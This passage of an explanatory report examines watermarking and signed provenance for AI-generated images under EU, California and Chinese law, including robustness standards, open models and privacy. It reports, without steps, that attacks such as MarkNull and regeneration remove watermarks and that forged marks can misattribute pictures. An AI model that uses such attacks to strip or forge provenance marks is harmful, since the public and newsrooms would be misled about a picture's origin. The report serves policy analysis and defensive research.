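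The researchers could safely call every contradiction an "authenticated fake" because all 500 pictures were synthetic. An editor can't do the same with a picture of unknown origin. A photographer may have used an AI tool to remove a lamp post, then exported the picture from a program that left that step out of the record. A forger may have put a copied watermark on a real photograph and signed the result as an edit. The detector may also be wrong. With a 0.1% false-positive rate, it would report about 1,000 contradictions in a million honestly signed camera photographs. A contradiction is a good reason to ask for the original file, but it does not show which signal to believe.

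Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed system that compared the mark with the signed record. By October, OpenAI's page was checking for both SynthID and C2PA, and Gemini could also read both, so some users can now see the two results together. That is an improvement on a site that reads only the signed record, even if no program compares the results.

The researchers also propose that editing programs check for watermarks before signing a record. This would catch the omission at its source, but each program would need a decoder for every major watermark. PixelSeal's decoder is public, so programs could include it. Google's portal can check for SynthID, but its terms forbid bulk checking, so Google would have to give the makers of editing software separate access to check every exported picture.

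## What the law requires, and whether the technique can deliver it

Google and OpenAI at first marked their AI-generated images voluntarily. China has required AI services to mark generated media since September 2025 and the European Union since August 2026, and California has passed a similar law. All three laws depend on marks that users rarely destroy by accident but can often destroy if they are determined to.

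### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate images, video, sound or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Providers are the companies or organisations that develop an AI system and offer it in the EU under their own name. Their marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" to the extent that this is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

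The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these words. A method is effective if it lets people distinguish the provider's output from other content, and reliable if it does so accurately under normal conditions. It is robust if it stays accurate after both common alterations and deliberate attacks, and interoperable if it works across different companies' systems. Technical feasibility does not depend on a particular company's resources, but no company has to use a method that is still experimental. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

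The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), gave providers whose systems were already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply. That period has ended, but nobody has to mark older output, so many synthetic pictures in circulation lawfully carry no mark. A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

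Standard editing is exempt from marking, and so are changes that do not substantially alter the picture or its meaning. The Commission's examples include removing red-eye, reducing noise and colouring a black-and-white photograph. Replacing a face requires a mark, and so does removing an object in a way that changes the picture's meaning. Using an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a real picture of a flood falls between these cases. The lamp post is irrelevant to whether the street flooded, but it could matter in a dispute over a car accident, and the editing software cannot predict how people will use the picture. A company can avoid the question by marking everything its tool returns, but then a detector will also find a mark on the picture of a real flood.

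### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) does not specify a technique, so the Commission's AI Office appointed six independent experts to describe ways of meeting it. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out separate rules for providers and for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. The final version appeared on June 10, 2026. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate, so signatories can use it to show compliance. Providers that do not sign have to justify their own methods and can expect more questions from the authorities.

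Signatories must use at least two layers of marking for images, video, sound, and text inside files such as PDFs, as long as no single technique meets all four legal requirements. The first layer is digitally signed metadata. The Code names no standard, but IPTC (2026), an organisation that develops metadata standards for the news industry, concludes that only C2PA fits the description. The second layer is an imperceptible watermark, which can survive a screenshot.

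Plain text needs only one layer, a watermark, because it has nowhere to carry metadata. Very short text does not need a watermark either, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) puts the dividing line at 200 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One layer is also enough for a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, if technical measures stop its output from leaving the product. A company may replace the two layers with a single technique if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well.

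Fingerprinting and logging are optional. A company may store a fingerprint of each output, or a log of the output itself, and compare suspect files with this record, but it cannot rely on the record alone. It also has to give users control over what it logs and how long it keeps the logs. According to Freshfields, the first draft required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary". Bontcheva and colleagues cite privacy, security, scale and cost as reasons for caution. Making these methods optional has a drawback, because a stored description of each picture can expose a copied watermark, and nobody can strip that description from the file.

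Every signatory must offer a detector for its own marks, and the general public must be able to use it if they may see the output. The detector must be free, though a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users if the detector is expensive to run. Fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and authorities must have free, unlimited checks. When Google opened its SynthID Detector in October, the tool had daily limits and its terms forbade bulk checking, so Google needs to give these groups some other form of access to meet its commitment.

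A detector's result must show whether it is based on metadata or a watermark, where technically feasible. A company that shuts down its detector without a replacement must hand it to the authorities so that they can still read old marks.

By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They may agree on a common way to route queries, run a joint detector, or add a publicly readable "signpost" to each picture that identifies the right detector. A public signpost is easy for attackers to find and perhaps to copy, and one watermark can damage another. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore require that the chosen solution not weaken a company's other watermarks and that it include safeguards against misuse.

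#### Removal and forgery under the Code

When a user uploads a picture that already has metadata marks, a signatory's system must keep them as far as is feasible. Signatories must forbid users and third parties from removing or tampering with these marks, with exceptions for security audits and research. This prohibition covers metadata but does not mention watermarks. For open-source systems, signatories need only recommend the practice in the documentation. Signatories may not market or promote tools whose purpose is to defeat any machine-readable mark on AI-generated media.

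Companies must also test their marks against deliberate removal, regeneration and copying, and check whether their detectors can identify marks that someone has tampered with to misrepresent a picture's origin. The Code does not tell companies how to prevent such forgery, for example by tying each mark to the picture's content.

#### Who has signed

The European Commission (2026) lists 103 organisations that had signed the provider section by November 18, 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, and Resemble AI, which makes the PerTh speech watermark. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, are not on the list. Not signing is not a violation, and these companies have the same legal duties as signatories wherever the Act covers their systems.

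### California and China

California enacted its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and expanded it in October 2025 through Assembly Bill 853. The Act applies to developers of publicly available generative systems with more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detector and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and sound; text is exempt. The disclosure must give the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible.

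The 2025 amendment moved the start of these duties to August 2, 2026, when the EU's also begin. It also gave duties to companies that do not generate media. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data that follows established standards and show users what they find, and they may not knowingly strip it. From the same date, websites that offer model weights or source code for download may not knowingly offer a generative system that leaves out the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let users of new devices record a picture's origin.

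China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on September 1, 2025. AI services must put a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Services must also add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead the public. If a user asks for a copy without this label, the service may provide one but must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

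In China, users must declare AI-generated content when they publish it, and platforms must check the metadata of what people post. If a platform finds a hidden label, it must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user has declared AI use, it must say that the content may be AI-generated. If it finds only other traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI-generated. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or provide tools or services that help others do so.

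| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers of generative systems, of any size | Developers with over a million monthly users | Providers of generative AI services |
| Hidden mark | Machine-readable; signed metadata and a watermark under the Code | Disclosure that is very hard to remove | Metadata; watermark encouraged |
| Who must preserve marks | Code signatories, for metadata; platforms encouraged | Large platforms, from 2027 | Platforms must check and label; nobody may maliciously remove labels |
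| Ban on removal | No general ban; signatories may not market tools for it | No general ban | Yes, if malicious, including tools |
| Ban on forgery | No general ban; signatories must test for it | No general ban | Yes, if malicious |
| Main duties begin | August 2, 2026; December 2 for older systems | August 2, 2026 | September 1, 2025 |

China's rules reach the most people but require the weakest mark, metadata that a screenshot removes. Without it, a platform has to rely on the user's honesty or on AI-media detectors. The EU's Code requires a much stronger mark, but the Commission confirms that a platform that only distributes other people's media has no marking duty under the AI Act. It "strongly encourages" platforms to preserve marks. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation, and reading marks is one way to do so.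 Of the three, only California's rules both require large platforms to preserve marks and restrict websites that distribute models.

### What "robust" can mean

Google's SynthID detector found 99.72% of marked photographs after severe everyday edits, but the MarkNull attack defeated SynthID in all 20 attempts. Whether the watermark counts as robust under the law depends on which of these results the authorities judge it by.

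Bontcheva and colleagues treat ordinary processing and attacks differently. For ordinary processing, such as compression, cropping, screenshots and printing followed by scanning, signatories must ensure that their marks are robust. For attacks, they must ensure that resilience "is assessed", and they choose which attacks are plausible enough to test. A more general sentence requires marks to maintain their intended performance under both, but only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. On this reading, a company could comply while using a watermark that known attacks remove, if it had tested for such attacks and no mature method did better.

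That is probably the only workable reading. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under their assumptions, no watermark can withstand every attack, so a law requiring such resistance would be impossible to meet. Surviving ordinary edits is a reasonable minimum, because those are most of what people do to pictures online.

Even for that minimum, the Code lists types of edit without specifying their strengths, a required detection rate or a maximum false-positive rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks against their own benchmarks. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026) counts the missing benchmarks among the Code's main unresolved problems and adds that much will depend on how national authorities judge compliance.

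In Google's published tests, the detection rate for WAM, Meta's watermark, ranged from 91% to 56%, depending on how severe the edits were and whether they were combined. A company could truthfully report either figure, or raise both by accepting more false positives. To make robustness figures comparable, the authorities would need to specify the edits, their strengths and the false-positive rate, and require one threshold for all the edits.

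The standard may also rise, because the Commission ties the duty to technology that is available and accepted as good practice, and expects providers to keep up with it. If companies can license a watermark that survives almost all everyday editing, as Google's partners can, other providers will find it harder to argue that a much weaker one is the best they can do. They might still object to depending on a competitor whose detector they cannot inspect.

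### When somebody strips the mark

The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) asks who is liable if a person removes a robust mark from a deepfake and spreads it online. The Commission's guidelines settle part of this question. The provider is responsible for whether its marking method met the legal standard, and a successful attack does not by itself prove that the method failed to meet it. A business that used AI to make the deepfake must label it visibly under a separate rule, Article 50(4), even if the hidden marks have been removed. The Act does not require a label from a broadcaster or platform that only passes on someone else's deepfake.

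The labelling rule also exempts deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity, including, according to the Commission, those they post on social media. Someone who generates a picture of a flood that never happened, removes the watermark and posts the result in a personal capacity may therefore break no transparency rule in the AI Act. They may still break other laws, such as those on fraud or defamation, or the terms of the service they used. In China, the same person would have to declare the picture as AI-generated and would be forbidden to maliciously remove the label.

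### Open models

People can also avoid marks by running a model that never adds them. The AI Act does not exempt open-source systems from marking, so if a developer publishes a complete image generator for anyone to download, its output must carry marks. But Article 50 covers AI systems, and the Commission explains that a model published on its own, as a component for others to build on, is not a system. A company that builds an image service on such a model becomes a provider and must mark the service's output. A person who runs the model at home for private use has no marking duty, and neither does the model's publisher.

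Slaughter and May point out that the first draft of the Code would have required the model developers that signed it to build in marks. The final version only encourages them to do so, which matches the limits of Article 50. A binding rule would have helped with careless users but would not have stopped determined ones, who can skip the step if separate software adds the mark, or weaken a mark in the model's weights by training the model further.

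California's rule for download sites addresses the point where most people obtain these models. It gives developers who want their models listed a reason to build marks into the weights, since weights alone cannot otherwise mark anything. But the rule applies only to sites that knowingly offer a system without disclosures. It doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and sites outside California's practical reach can keep offering unmarked models. All three sets of rules therefore work mainly on commercial services. A missing mark will remain weak evidence that a picture is real while capable unmarked models circulate.

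### Would a ban on removal tools hinder research?

Much of what is known about the weaknesses of watermarks comes from people who built removal tools. Defenders need these tools too. Goonatilake and Ateniese needed thousands of samples from each of six removers to train classifiers to recognise their traces, and the Code requires signatories to test their marks against attacks. A ban that kept researchers from building or sharing removers would make it harder for companies to measure robustness and would have little effect on attackers who ignored it.

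The EU Code's ban binds only signatories and covers only the marketing and promotion of tools whose purpose is to defeat marks. In the AI Act, making something available on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. A university that publishes attack code with a paper is unlikely to be affected. It is less clear whether the ban covers researchers at Google, Meta or another signatory who release code for free. Bontcheva and colleagues include an exception for research and security audits in the Code's rules on metadata, but not in its ban on removal tools. Adding the exception there would remove the doubt with little downside.

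China's ban is broader because it applies to everyone, and its effect on research depends on what "maliciously" means. A researcher who tests a watermark to report its flaws is presumably not malicious. But the ban also covers providing tools for others' malicious acts, and someone who publishes working code can't control who uses it. This uncertainty could discourage publication even if the authorities never prosecuted a researcher.

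Neither ban can do much about general-purpose software, including the public image models that MarkNull and regeneration attacks rely on. A ban based on purpose can push openly advertised "watermark remover" services out of legitimate app stores, which would make removal less convenient for casual users. Researchers can also limit the risk, as Jiang and colleagues did by telling Amazon about their attack and withholding the code.

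### The case for mandatory marking

The strongest argument for a legal duty is scale. Bontcheva and colleagues write that AI systems produce large quantities of content that people find increasingly hard to tell from human work. People cannot examine every picture they see, but software can check each one for a mark in a fraction of a second. The Commission expects large platforms to find and label AI-generated media this way. Gunn and colleagues suggested a similar use for their undetectable watermark.

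A voluntary system does this poorly because too many generators don't mark their output. In the earlier example of a platform with 1.01 million images, 60,000 were synthetic but only 10,000 of those carried a mark. Synthetic images still made up 5.0% of the images the detector did not flag. If a legal duty raised the number of marked images to 54,000, the same detector would reduce that share to 0.7%. The improvement comes entirely from wider use of marks, which a law can bring about.

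Marking also works when people do not think to remove the mark. Someone who posts a generated picture as a joke has no reason to remove its watermark, and the people who share it as news usually do not know it has one. The fabricated picture of Senator Mitch McConnell, for example, still had its SynthID mark after spreading as screenshots. Removing a mark takes effort and some knowledge, and many people who mislead others online will not bother.

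### The case against relying on it

The remaining 0.7% in this calculation would include most of the pictures whose makers took care to avoid marks, and these are more likely than others to be part of a deliberate deception. If people come to expect a mark on everything synthetic, they may trust those pictures more than before. The misleading signed records that Nemecek and colleagues tested pose a related danger.

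Google raises a different concern in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), which warns that overlapping labels and legal disclosures could make it harder for people to get the context they need. Google has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the concern has some basis. If the same label appears on an invented flood and on a real one with a lamp post edited out, readers may stop paying attention to it.

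False attribution is a more serious objection, because it harms people who did nothing wrong. Müller and colleagues warn that a forged mark can get a customer blamed for somebody else's picture, and Wang and colleagues warn that it can help people dismiss real evidence as fake. Wider marking makes both problems worse, since it gives forgers more marks to copy and the public more reason to trust marks. The Commission insists that a mark or label should not affect whether content is judged illegal. It would be sensible for newsrooms and courts to have a similar rule, that a watermark is not enough to prove who or what made a picture.

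#### Privacy

A watermark can carry a customer's identity without the customer's knowledge. The Commission says that marking concerns how content was made, not who created it, so companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Under that guidance, a payload that names the user would be hard to justify. California requires a unique identifier and a time, while China requires a reference number. These don't name the user, but a company that records which account received each identifier or number can trace content to that account. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company keeps such records.

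WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with people who film abuses, commented on the second draft of the Code. It argued that details of the tools, models and operations behind a picture should be mandatory, while anything that points to a person or to identifying circumstances should stay protected by default. It objected that the draft gave up transparency to protect privacy by making the whole history optional. The final Code still only encourages companies to record the name of the system and the type of edit.

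WITNESS's distinction fits the evidence better than the final text does. An editor who finds a mark on a picture of a flood mainly needs to know whether AI invented the street or removed a lamp post from it, and a record of the operation would show this without naming the photographer. An exact time combined with a rare tool can still sometimes identify a person. Signed metadata has room for the full description, but a screenshot destroys it. To make the information survive, a company would have to put a short code for the type of edit into the watermark, or use the watermark to point to a stored record, which again raises the question of what else the company keeps there.
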